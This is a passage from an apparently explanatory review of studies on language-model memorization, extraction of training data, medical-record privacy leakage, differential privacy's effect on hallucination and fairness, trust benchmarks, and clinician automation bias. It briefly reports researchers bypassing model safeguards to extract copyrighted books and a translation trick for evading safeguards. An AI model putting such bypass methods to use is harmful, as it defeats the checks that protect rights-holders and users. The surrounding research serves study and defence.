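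More recent work has recovered whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. After bypassing safeguards, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without any bypass. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, but most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies.

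These models are more than a year old, and a famous novel is a special case because copies and quotations of it are common on the web. The results show that a chatbot's safeguards can fail to block text it has memorized, but they are weak evidence about whether it would reveal a letter or medical file that appeared in the training data once. Fine-tuning may weaken the safeguards further. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning led three leading models to reproduce text from books word for word.

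### When a match is evidence of memorization

The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document. The tester gives the model the first 50, and the extraction succeeds if the model reproduces the other 50 exactly. Some studies use much shorter passages, which a good model can often complete without having seen them.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model correctly completes text it could not have memorized. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 similar passages dated after its training ended. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the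 rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all the matches in the training passages reflected real memorization.

A model can also memorize a passage that nobody could realistically extract. If it produces the passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave some book passages a probability far above that of comparable unseen text, but still extremely small. If a passage has a 10⁻²¹ chance of appearing per request, an attacker sending a thousand requests a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of extracting it. Judged against unseen text, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% of it word for word. The smaller figure is more relevant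 to a patient worried about what a stranger could obtain, although a court deciding whether a model contains a copy of a book may care about the larger one.

### Membership inference at scale

The strongest membership attacks compare the target model with many reference models, some trained with the record in question and some without it, and check which group the target resembles. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that without this comparison, an attack tends to confuse a predictable record that was not in the training data with an unusual one that was. A routine discharge letter could appear to be training data because all such letters are alike.

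Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so for years nobody knew whether membership inference attacks on large language models failed because the attacks were weak or because the models revealed little about their training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Under typical training conditions, with one pass through the data, the attack worked but not well, with an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699, where 0.5 is chance.

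The test worked better when models had trained on the same data more than once. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This supports Mireshghallah and Li's concern about fine-tuning on private records. But the largest of these models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

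Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but their non-members were documents written after the model's training, so the attacks may have detected newer subject matter rather than membership. Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia comparison has a similar weakness. If the articles from 2024 were harder to predict than the older ones, the true share of false matches in the 10-token test is above a quarter.

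Hayes and colleagues also found that 713 of the 1,000 records their attack flagged most confidently were in the training data, but they could not realistically extract any of them. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A hospital therefore can't use a good result on an extraction test as a substitute for a membership test, or vice versa.

### Six tests for a health-record model

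Some medical models learn from codes instead of text. They take in a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, and predict the next codes. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six privacy tests for such models and applies them to EHRMamba2. That model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of hospital records with names and other identifiers removed.

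A model may be meant to predict disease, so a correct prediction is not necessarily a leak. The researchers want a model to suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's record, including the diagnosis, was in the training data.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result for EHRMamba2 |
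|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compared 100 generated codes with the patient's real record | Closer matches with longer prompts, but the best ones were mostly routine laboratory results |
| Sensitivity | Removed a sensitive diagnosis from the prompt and checked whether the model supplied it | None supplied from age alone, more with longer prompts |
| Probing | Trained a second program to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal summary of a patient | Close to chance |
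| Membership inference | Compared the model's confidence on training records and other records | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changed the patient's age and checked whether the sensitive prediction survived | In the two main examples, it held for patients of similar ages |
| Subgroup | Repeated the checks on patients with rare codes and patients over 85 | Two worrying cases among rare codes, none among the over-85s |

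The researchers varied what an attacker might already know: nothing, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record. In the sensitivity test, they generated many possible continuations for each patient and flagged a diagnosis if it appeared in more than 30% of them. The table below shows how many flags were correct. Its totals are calculated from the published counts and precision.

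| What the attacker knows | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 of 17 | 49 of 105 | 8 of 9 |
| First 20 codes | 8 of 18 | 41 of 69 | 11 of 15 |
| First 50 codes | 23 of 56 | 162 of 281 | 202 of 280 |

With 50 codes from a patient's record, 72% of the model's flags for a mental health diagnosis were correct, although only 6% of patients had one. But the model flagged only 11% of the patients who had one, and an attacker who has 50 codes from a patient's record already knows a lot about that patient.

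Tonekaboni and colleagues then looked at individual flags. One patient's record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor could also reasonably infer. Another record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had gone to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which the researchers treated as suspicious because they saw no relevant clue. That is debatable, since a doctor might well ask a middle-aged patient with repeated falls about drinking.

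The perturbation test should help settle such cases. If the model predicts hepatitis C for a patient aged 52 but not for an otherwise identical patient aged 51 or 53, it has probably memorized the individual. To check the method, the researchers built a toy model that always produced a rare code after one particular opening. Changing the first item of that opening cut how often the code appeared from 100% to about 2.5%. In the two main examples from EHRMamba2, for hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction barely changed at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

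This test can misclassify memorization as a general pattern, because 50 codes may identify a patient even with the wrong age attached. A model that recognized the codes would keep making the same prediction. A better check would be to run the sensitivity test on similar patients whose records were not in the training data. If the model guessed their diagnoses equally well, memorization could not explain its success.

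The reassuring results also vary in strength. The membership test compared overall scores for 10,000 records rather than measuring how many members an attacker could identify at a very low false positive rate, so it could have missed a few exposed patients. Sensitive diagnoses were scarce among patients over 85, which left little for the model to reveal. The two worrying cases in the subgroup test are ambiguous because the rare codes involved, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, themselves point strongly to substance abuse and mental illness.

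### Models fine-tuned on clinical notes

Free text contains names, family stories and turns of phrase that are missing from coded data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned two small open models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. They gave the models the opening of each record and counted how often the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original.

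| Tokens supplied | Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Llama 3 after | Med-Llama-3 before | Med-Llama-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

Models that had never trained on these records still matched 7% to 9% of them when given 500 tokens, probably because clinical notes are repetitive. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* describes a similar argument by Lukas and colleagues, that cues in a prompt can inflate estimates of memorization. Fine-tuning still raised the match rate by about 21 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from learning the hospital's standard phrases. A test on unseen notes from the same hospital could have measured this effect.

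The fine-tuned Llama 3 also reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information across 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The total overstates the harm to patients, since the example given for a name is a doctor signing a report, and some details may have been copied from the prompt. Li and colleagues do not give a count for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many of the 3,192 came from training.

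The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 128 additional sensitive details. Thirty were identifiers that the automatic detector had missed, though 23 of those were only the patient's sex. The other 98 are more troubling because they fall outside the usual definition of an identifier, so a hospital could remove every name from its notes and still leave them in. They included 19 mentions of drug, alcohol or similar histories and two of family trauma.

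Fine-tuning also raised the share of cases in which Llama 3's first suggested diagnosis was correct, from 48.6% to 54.8%. For Med-Llama-3, memorization was already rising by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh. With openings of 100 tokens, the reproduction rate was 7.5% after seven passes and 11.6% after ten, so a hospital that stops training when accuracy peaks will avoid some memorization but not all of it.

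These figures understate the worst case, because Li and colleagues used plain prompts and did not try to attack the models. However, their method requires the opening text of a patient's record, which a former employee might have but a stranger usually would not.

### Leakage from a record in the prompt

*MedPriv-Bench* tests contextual leakage, in which a model reveals private information from the text it is given, so its results don't measure what a model memorized in training. To build it, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) added invented private facts to published case reports. The facts concerned mental health, stigmatized behaviour or living conditions, or gave clues to the patient's identity. For each case, the researchers wrote a medical question that the facts would help to answer. They gave the model the question and the altered report, then measured how useful its response was and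 how many of the facts it revealed.

The paper counts nine models, although its results table names eight. A model's clinical usefulness did not indicate how well it protected privacy. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness and revealed 94.2% of the private facts, while GPT-5-nano scored 4.89 and revealed 57.1%. Medical specialization did not help either, as Med42-v2-70B, built for medicine, revealed 77.6%.

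Guan and colleagues tried three protective strategies. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 80.0% to 48.6% but left Qwen 3.6's almost unchanged, at 74.0% compared with 74.8%. They also fine-tuned two models on privacy-conscious answers. The third strategy, local differential privacy, adds randomness to the choice of each word. Here are the results for the smaller Med42 model:

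| Protection | Usefulness (out of 5) | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 72.8% |
| Privacy instruction | 3.71 | 67.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 4.25 | 38.9% |
| Local differential privacy | 3.03 | 20.5% |

Fine-tuning looks best because it improved both measures, but the training examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning what scores well on that benchmark. A 100-word limit was simpler and cut the share of GPT-5-nano's answers that revealed any private fact from 54.6% to 14.8%, while usefulness fell only from 4.88 to 4.53.

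The benchmark's automatic judge is a serious weakness. On a sample of answers, it found leaks in 63.7%, while human raters found them in 47.3%. The judge's leak rates were 80% for Qwen 3.6 and 28% for GPT-5-nano, but the raters' rate was 41% for both. The benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing between those two models, although the raters also found leaks in many answers.

Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on who reads it. In one of the paper's examples, a patient lives in a car and has nowhere to refrigerate injections. The researchers' preferred answer mentions only "proper medication storage". That wording would suit a letter to an outsider, but a nurse planning the patient's discharge needs to know that the patient lives in a car.

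### Defences against training-data leakage

Removing identifiers from clinical data is standard practice and worthwhile, since a model can't reveal a name that was never in its training text. But as the Yale results show, automatic tools miss some identifiers, and an unusual combination of illness, family and treatment can identify one person even when every identifier has been removed.

Li and colleagues also recommend removing duplicates, but they did not test this. The membership results support it indirectly, because training on each record twice made members easier to detect. Removing duplicates is difficult in hospitals because clinicians copy earlier notes into later ones with small changes, so software that deletes only exact copies will leave the same patient's details in many places. Removing duplicates also cannot protect a record that appears only once.

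Differential privacy, which mathematically limits any one example's influence on a model, also covers such records. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The training software capped how far each passage could shift the model at each step, then added random noise. The privacy budget ε was at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

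Google then ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma with about a million training samples, supplying 50 tokens from each and checking whether the model reproduced the next 50. Google found no exact matches and no near matches, defined as differing by at most 10%. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorization, although the rate had been falling with each generation. Training with differential privacy substantially reduced the model's performance. Google puts VaultGemma's general performance on a par with ordinary models from about five years earlier, and Ramesh and Pruthi also found it less factually accurate than an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

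The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For someone whose details appear in seven sequences, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 14, which would allow those sequences to make an output up to *e*¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely. That is very weak formal protection, even though the test detected no leak. A long medical history split across several sequences would have the same problem.

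Differential privacy protects only the data used in the training stages where the developer applies it. If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own notes without differential privacy, the model's privacy guarantee does not cover those notes. If the hospital applies differential privacy while fine-tuning a model that was pretrained without it, this protects the hospital's patients but not the people in the pretraining data.

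### Harmless repetition and exposed individuals

There is good evidence that much of what models repeat is harmless. Li and colleagues read 400 long passages in which the output of a model trained on clinical guidelines matched its training data, and 192 were the same website disclaimer. The records that EHRMamba2 reconstructed most closely consisted largely of normal test results, and when it generated records freely, it produced rare codes less often than they occur in real patients. On this view, a finding such as "the model reproduces 5% of its training records" mostly reflects how repetitive medical writing is.

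The opposing view is that an average counts every passage equally, while harm falls on particular people. Suppose a model reproduces part of 500 records out of 10,000, and 499 of the matches are boilerplate but the other is a patient's psychiatric history. The rate of harmful disclosure is 0.01%, but anyone who finds the right prompt can read that history. Feldman's theory suggests that the patient is likely to be unusual, because memorizing rare cases benefits a model most. An attacker also chooses whom to look for, so what the model tends to write without targeted prompting is only a partial guide to the risk.

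Even a large test that finds no matches can miss people whose data the model would reveal. If a random sample of a million passages contains no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. VaultGemma's training data held roughly 13 billion sequences, so that rate would mean up to about 38,000 leaks. Unlike sampling, VaultGemma's differential privacy limits the risk to each of those sequences.

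For medical and legal records, the concern about individuals is more persuasive, because a hospital or law firm owes confidentiality to each patient or client. But since there is evidence that harmless text inflates the rates, a hospital testing its model should exclude boilerplate and anything a model not trained on its records could guess, then count the patients whose information its own model still reveals. It should also test the records it would least want to leak, because a random sample may miss them.

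## Tests that measure several failures together

A change that reduces one failure can make another worse, and a developer will notice this only by testing the same model for both. Feldman's theory implies that differential privacy will make some answers about rare cases worse because it limits memorization. The theory doesn't predict whether the model will then say less or make things up.

### Whether private training increases hallucination

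Ramesh and Pruthi tested this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They chose an old model because its training data is public and ends in 2020, so they could find Wikipedia articles that it had not been trained on. They collected 124 articles about AI and 231 newer ones about science, mixed them with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-J on the mixture with and without differential privacy. The privacy budget ε was 16 or, for stronger protection, 8.

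Each copy then wrote several versions of each article from its title. Software split the text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. For example, "GPTZero, launched in 2023, detects AI-written text" would become two claims, one about the launch date and one about the purpose. A language model checked every claim against the real article, and the score is the average share of claims that the article supports.

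| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 percentage points on AI and 4.0 on science. Private fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. At ε = 8, the AI score fell slightly below its starting point, possibly by chance. So most of the harm came from facts that the private models failed to learn.

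The private models' AI articles were only slightly shorter, averaging 80 to 82 words compared with 87 for the ordinary model, and the private models filled the gaps with invented details. When the title was "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google AI system, the ordinary model correctly identified it as an AI model but wrongly wrote that it generated molecular structures. Both private models described a video game, and the one with ε = 16 added that it had two types of enemies.

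The differences from ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant when the researchers counted every generated article separately. But articles on the same topic are not independent, so the researchers also compared the models' worst articles on each topic. On that stricter test, the difference at ε = 16 on AI articles could be due to chance.

Five computer science students also rated claims from the ordinary model and the private model (ε = 16). On 15 AI topics where the software had given both models a score of at least 50%, the students found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. On 15 topics with low scores, they found support for 19% and 9%, respectively.

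The students' ratings agreed only moderately with the software's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 to 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.23 to 0.34 for the private one. The software was therefore less reliable on the private model, which mattered more. Since the students found a larger gap than the software did, the software may have understated the problem.

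A developer could easily miss this effect by judging privately trained models by perplexity, as researchers often do. Perplexity is lower when text is more predictable. The private models' articles often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model's, even though they contained more unsupported claims.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew. On 250 articles from its original training data, it scored 30.4% without differential privacy, 29.5% at ε = 16 and 30.6% at ε = 8. If clinical text behaves the same way, a hospital that fine-tunes privately on its own notes has little reason to worry that the model will forget general medicine; the risk is mainly to facts that appear only in the notes.

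The private models did better in one appendix result. When Ramesh and Pruthi left the test articles out of fine-tuning, the median score on science topics was 36.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16 and 25.7% without it. The models had nothing new to learn about those topics, so differential privacy may have helped by limiting what they learned from unrelated articles. But some averages in the same table are too high to be consistent with its quartiles, so this result needs checking.

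The gap was larger for a model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google pretrained VaultGemma with ε = 2, and the model reproduced no training text in Google's tests, but it scored well below an ordinary Gemma model of about the same size.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Random older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
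| GPT-2 XL, from 2019 | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

The most striking result is in the science column, where VaultGemma did no better than a model that predates the articles, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on them. The comparison with Gemma 3 is not controlled, because the two models had different training data. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's training data but is twice as large, also beat it on all three sets. Private training is the most likely cause of the gap, but neither comparison isolates its effect.

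### Why noise leads to false statements

Ramesh and Pruthi propose that the noise in private training flattens the model's predictions, making likely next words less likely and unlikely ones more likely. Suppose a model gives the correct dose of a drug a probability of 60% and four wrong doses 10% each. If noise changes these to 40% and 15%, the chance of writing a wrong dose rises from 40% to 60%. Always picking the most likely word would still produce the correct dose, unless the noise also made a wrong dose the most likely.

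To check this, the researchers counted how many candidate words it took to cover 90% of the probability at each point in a text. Private models spread that probability over more words, especially at ε = 8. But their predictions were also flatter on the older articles, where accuracy did not fall, so flatter predictions alone can't explain the errors. The researchers think the order of the candidates must also change. The private and ordinary models' candidate lists overlapped more on familiar articles (0.71, where 1 means identical) than on new ones (0.62). This fits the explanation, but the difference is modest, and the measure compares which words are on the lists, not their order.

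They also repeated Miao and Kearns's simplest experiment, with invented statements about people, foods and places. Giving some training facts extra weight reduced hallucination a little, while adding noise increased it. Both changes miscalibrate the model, but noise does so by spreading probability to combinations that never occurred. Both results are consistent with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not guarantee that it will.

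Another experiment measured how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. The researchers trained GPT-2 on made-up facts of the form "the capital of Zephyria is Mordath". Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, which gives almost no formal privacy protection, it needed a fact to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned nothing.

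These thresholds should not be applied to a hospital, because the training set had only 580 sentences and the model learned from about 64 at a time. Noise matters less when each update combines thousands of examples, as in the GPT-J experiment. The general pattern probably does carry over, so a model trained with differential privacy could learn a drug interaction that appears in thousands of notes but not a reaction recorded in one patient's file. Differential privacy is meant to have that effect, but it becomes harmful when the model answers a question about the rare reaction anyway.

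Ramesh and Pruthi did not test whether teaching a private model to abstain would prevent this. They also did not test privacy methods that act while a model answers from retrieved documents, but they cite Joo and colleagues (2026), who found that such a method also increased hallucination. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, and encyclopedia articles differ from clinical notes, so the size of the effect in a modern medical system is unknown.

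### Truthfulness, fairness and privacy in finance

Another approach is to score each finished model on several failures. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 15,680 tasks that covered seven qualities, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Four of the models were commercial, four were general open models and three were fine-tuned for finance.

The hallucination test used questions about company accounts, with the figures needed to answer them removed. The correct response was to decline, and the model also had to state whether it was certain. Qwen3 invented an answer 18.4% of the time and Llama 4 38.5%. Every model marked at least 79% of its invented answers as certain, so a credit analyst would gain little by asking the model if it was sure.

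Models that rarely invented figures could still do poorly on calculations with real figures. Qwen3 invented answers slightly less often than o4-mini, but on separate calculation questions it was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for o4-mini.

In one fairness test, models predicted whether people in a set of German credit records would default, and researchers then changed details such as age and sex. Two of the finance models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, scored best for correct predictions that stayed the same after these changes. A second test compared how readily models recommended buying shares in different industries. The average gap between industries was 0.17 standard deviations for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.17 for o4-mini. This is not bias in the sense used here, because industries are not groups of people. Part of o4-mini's large gap may also come from a difference in method, since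 the researchers used the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" when a model provided them and counted its recommendations when it did not.

The privacy test put details such as a Social Security number in the prompt and asked the model for one of them. A refusal counted as the right response. o4-mini did best, and all three finance models did badly, including the two that had done best on credit fairness.

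Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for finance made the models worse at protecting private information. But they did not test the general models that the finance models were built from, so they cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the starting model. Two of the three models tested also have only 7 billion parameters, which is small. The test counts refusal as correct whoever is asking, although a bank employee may have a good reason to look up a customer's account number.

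### The fairest models in a counselling test leaked the most

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on eight qualities that matter in mental health support. Six were general models and six were specialized for medicine or counselling.

To test fairness, the researchers removed clues to identity from conversations with people in distress. They then added a race, sex, age group, religion or income level and had each model write a supportive reply. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 0 to 5 for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.02 to 0.04 points for GPT-5.1, 0.25 for Meditron3-70B and 0.29 for PsycoLLM. GPT-5.1's gap may be small partly because it averaged 4.95 out of 5 on this kind of task, which leaves little room for scores to differ between groups.

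The leakage test measured whether models revealed private information from the prompt. In one case, a client tells a counsellor about exam stress and a feeling that life is meaningless. A colleague then asks about the client and mentions a bonus for sharing cases, and the model must suggest what the counsellor should say. General models typically revealed private information in more than half of their replies, and specialized models in more than 40%.

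The table gives five models' ranks among the 12, where 1 is best. The column "Judging what is private" ranks models by how closely their judgments of what is private matched people's.

| Model | Medical knowledge | Fairness | Judging what is private | Not leaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| MentalLLaMA | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
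| Meditron3-70B | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The three fairest models also leaked the most private information. Across all 12, the rank correlation between fairness and privacy protection was −0.52, which could be chance with so few models. GPT-5.1 was the best at identifying what people consider private but one of the worst at protecting it, so a questionnaire may not show whether a model will leak private information.

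Low leakage doesn't always reflect good judgment. MentalLLaMA answered only 24.7% of the medical knowledge questions correctly, and a model that gives vague or irrelevant replies may protect a secret by accident. A clinic would need to know how many replies were useful and also revealed no secrets, which separate rankings can't show.

### Accuracy that varies between groups

Xiong and colleagues compared the quality of replies to test for a kind of bias that audits of yes-or-no decisions can miss. A model may be polite to everyone and still give some users worse information. If that information is false, the answer shows both hallucination and bias.

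An average error rate can hide a gap between languages. Suppose a model answers 900 questions in English with 5% wrong and 100 in Hausa with 30% wrong. Its overall error rate is 7.5%, which is not the rate in either language. To find the gap, a tester has to ask equivalent questions in both languages and check whether the answers are true. Hu and colleagues used Hausa only to test whether translating a request for help with a financial crime would get past a model's safeguards.

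Differential privacy can widen such gaps, as Feldman's theory predicts. One reason is that the added noise can obscure a small group's examples. Suppose private training caps each example's pull on the model at 1 unit and adds noise of about 20 units. If 1,000 examples from a large group pull in the same direction, their total can reach 1,000 units, which makes the noise only 2% of the total. If a small group has 30 examples, their total is at most 30 units, so the noise is at least two thirds of it. The model can therefore learn the large group's pattern and miss the small group's. The cap can make this worse because it most reduces the pull of examples the model predicts badly, which often come from small groups.

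Ramesh and Pruthi cite studies in which private training made classifiers and language models less fair, including Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov's *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They also cite training methods that balance privacy and fairness better, so the loss of fairness depends partly on the method. Their own experiments did not compare groups of people. A hospital that adopts private training should therefore measure accuracy separately for its smaller patient groups, as well as check for false statements overall.

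### What a single trust score hides

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these test suites, covers 121 models. It combines 46 tests into nine scores from 0 to 100, including scores for hallucination, fairness and privacy, and averages the nine into an overall score. Higher is always better, so a high hallucination score means few hallucinations.

| Model | Hallucination | Fairness | Privacy | Overall |
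|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 83.9 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.7 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 67.5 | 91.1 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 71.5 | 71.2 | 48.4 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.9 | 50.9 | 86.2 | 63.9 |

Models that hallucinated less also tended to write more secure code, with a correlation of 0.73. Privacy scores were nearly unrelated to most other scores, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13, so buyers can't use a model's general quality to judge how well it protects privacy.

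Part of the reason may be the makeup of the privacy score, which averages four tests. Two measure whether email addresses and personal details can be extracted from text that a model may have memorized, one checks whether the model refuses to disclose sensitive details, and one compares its opinions about privacy with people's. A very small model such as Llama 3.2 1B may do well on the first two simply because it has memorized little. The last test converts a correlation between −1 and 1 into a score between 0 and 100, so a model whose opinions are unrelated to people's would still get 50.

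Deniz and colleagues also report that privacy often worsens as models advance. Their main example is a fall of 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but their appendix shows that the model labelled "GPT-5" was GPT-5 mini. The example is weak evidence about progress between generations because the later model was also smaller. Privacy scores fell in most of the other families they compared, but some of those pairs also differed greatly in size or design.

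The overall score depends on how much weight each part receives. When the researchers reweighted the scores of the top 15 models for six uses, four different models came first. GPT-4o ranked first for research, third for healthcare and fourteenth for writing code. Claude Haiku 4.5 led for healthcare with 81.6, ahead of GPT-5 mini with 81.2, but that difference is too small to decide which model to buy. When the researchers tried 10,000 random sets of weights, one of the four models with the highest overall scores came first in 82% of them. The overall score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to choose between strong models.

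Even with different weights, an average can let a high score on one quality make up for a failure on another. Qwen3.5 27B came ninth overall despite having the lowest privacy score in the top 20, partly because it scored 99.5 for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. Resisting those attempts does not prevent the model from revealing a patient's details in an ordinary letter.

A buyer can instead set a minimum score for each type of failure that matters. If a hospital required at least 75 for both hallucination and privacy, only two of the top 20 models would qualify, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, while GPT-5 mini, which ranks first overall, would not. The hospital would still have to choose its own minimums and check that models meet them on its own tasks, in every language its patients use, because all 46 tests are in English.

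## Trials and surveys of professionals who use AI

A model's error rate describes its output before anyone reads it. A doctor who uses the model may catch a mistake, or accept one she would not have made alone. She may reject good advice, or leave an important symptom out of her question. Her error rate can therefore be higher or lower than the model's, and researchers can measure it only by giving doctors the model and checking their work.

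In a randomized trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model. Skilled and unskilled people are equally likely to be in either group, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck probably comes from the model. To measure automation bias, researchers can offer everyone a model and randomly choose who receives advice that contains errors.

### Right answers gained and lost

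*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw AI advice. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. CORA, a retrieval system running on the open model Llama-4 Scout, then showed them an answer with citations, and they could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

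The published counts make it possible to work out what happened in all 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by copying it every time. They missed 61 right answers by rejecting its good advice and gave up 17 by accepting its bad advice. Without these errors, they would have been right in 94.0% of decisions.

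In most of those 17 cases, the physicians thought that a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer. They gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw such support, compared with 2 of the 25 where they did not. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. Still, the physicians had the sources in front of them and had to rate each one, which is more checking than most people do at work.

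There was no group that simply answered twice without AI, so a second look may account for part of the overall gain.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

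The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14 points are an average over six cases, only three of which had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the drop on the faulty cases was about 28 points. The course clearly did not fully protect physicians from faulty advice, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also can't show whether physicians would have done better without AI, because the comparison group had error-free AI advice.

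*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy well below its unaided level. The review also cites evidence that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

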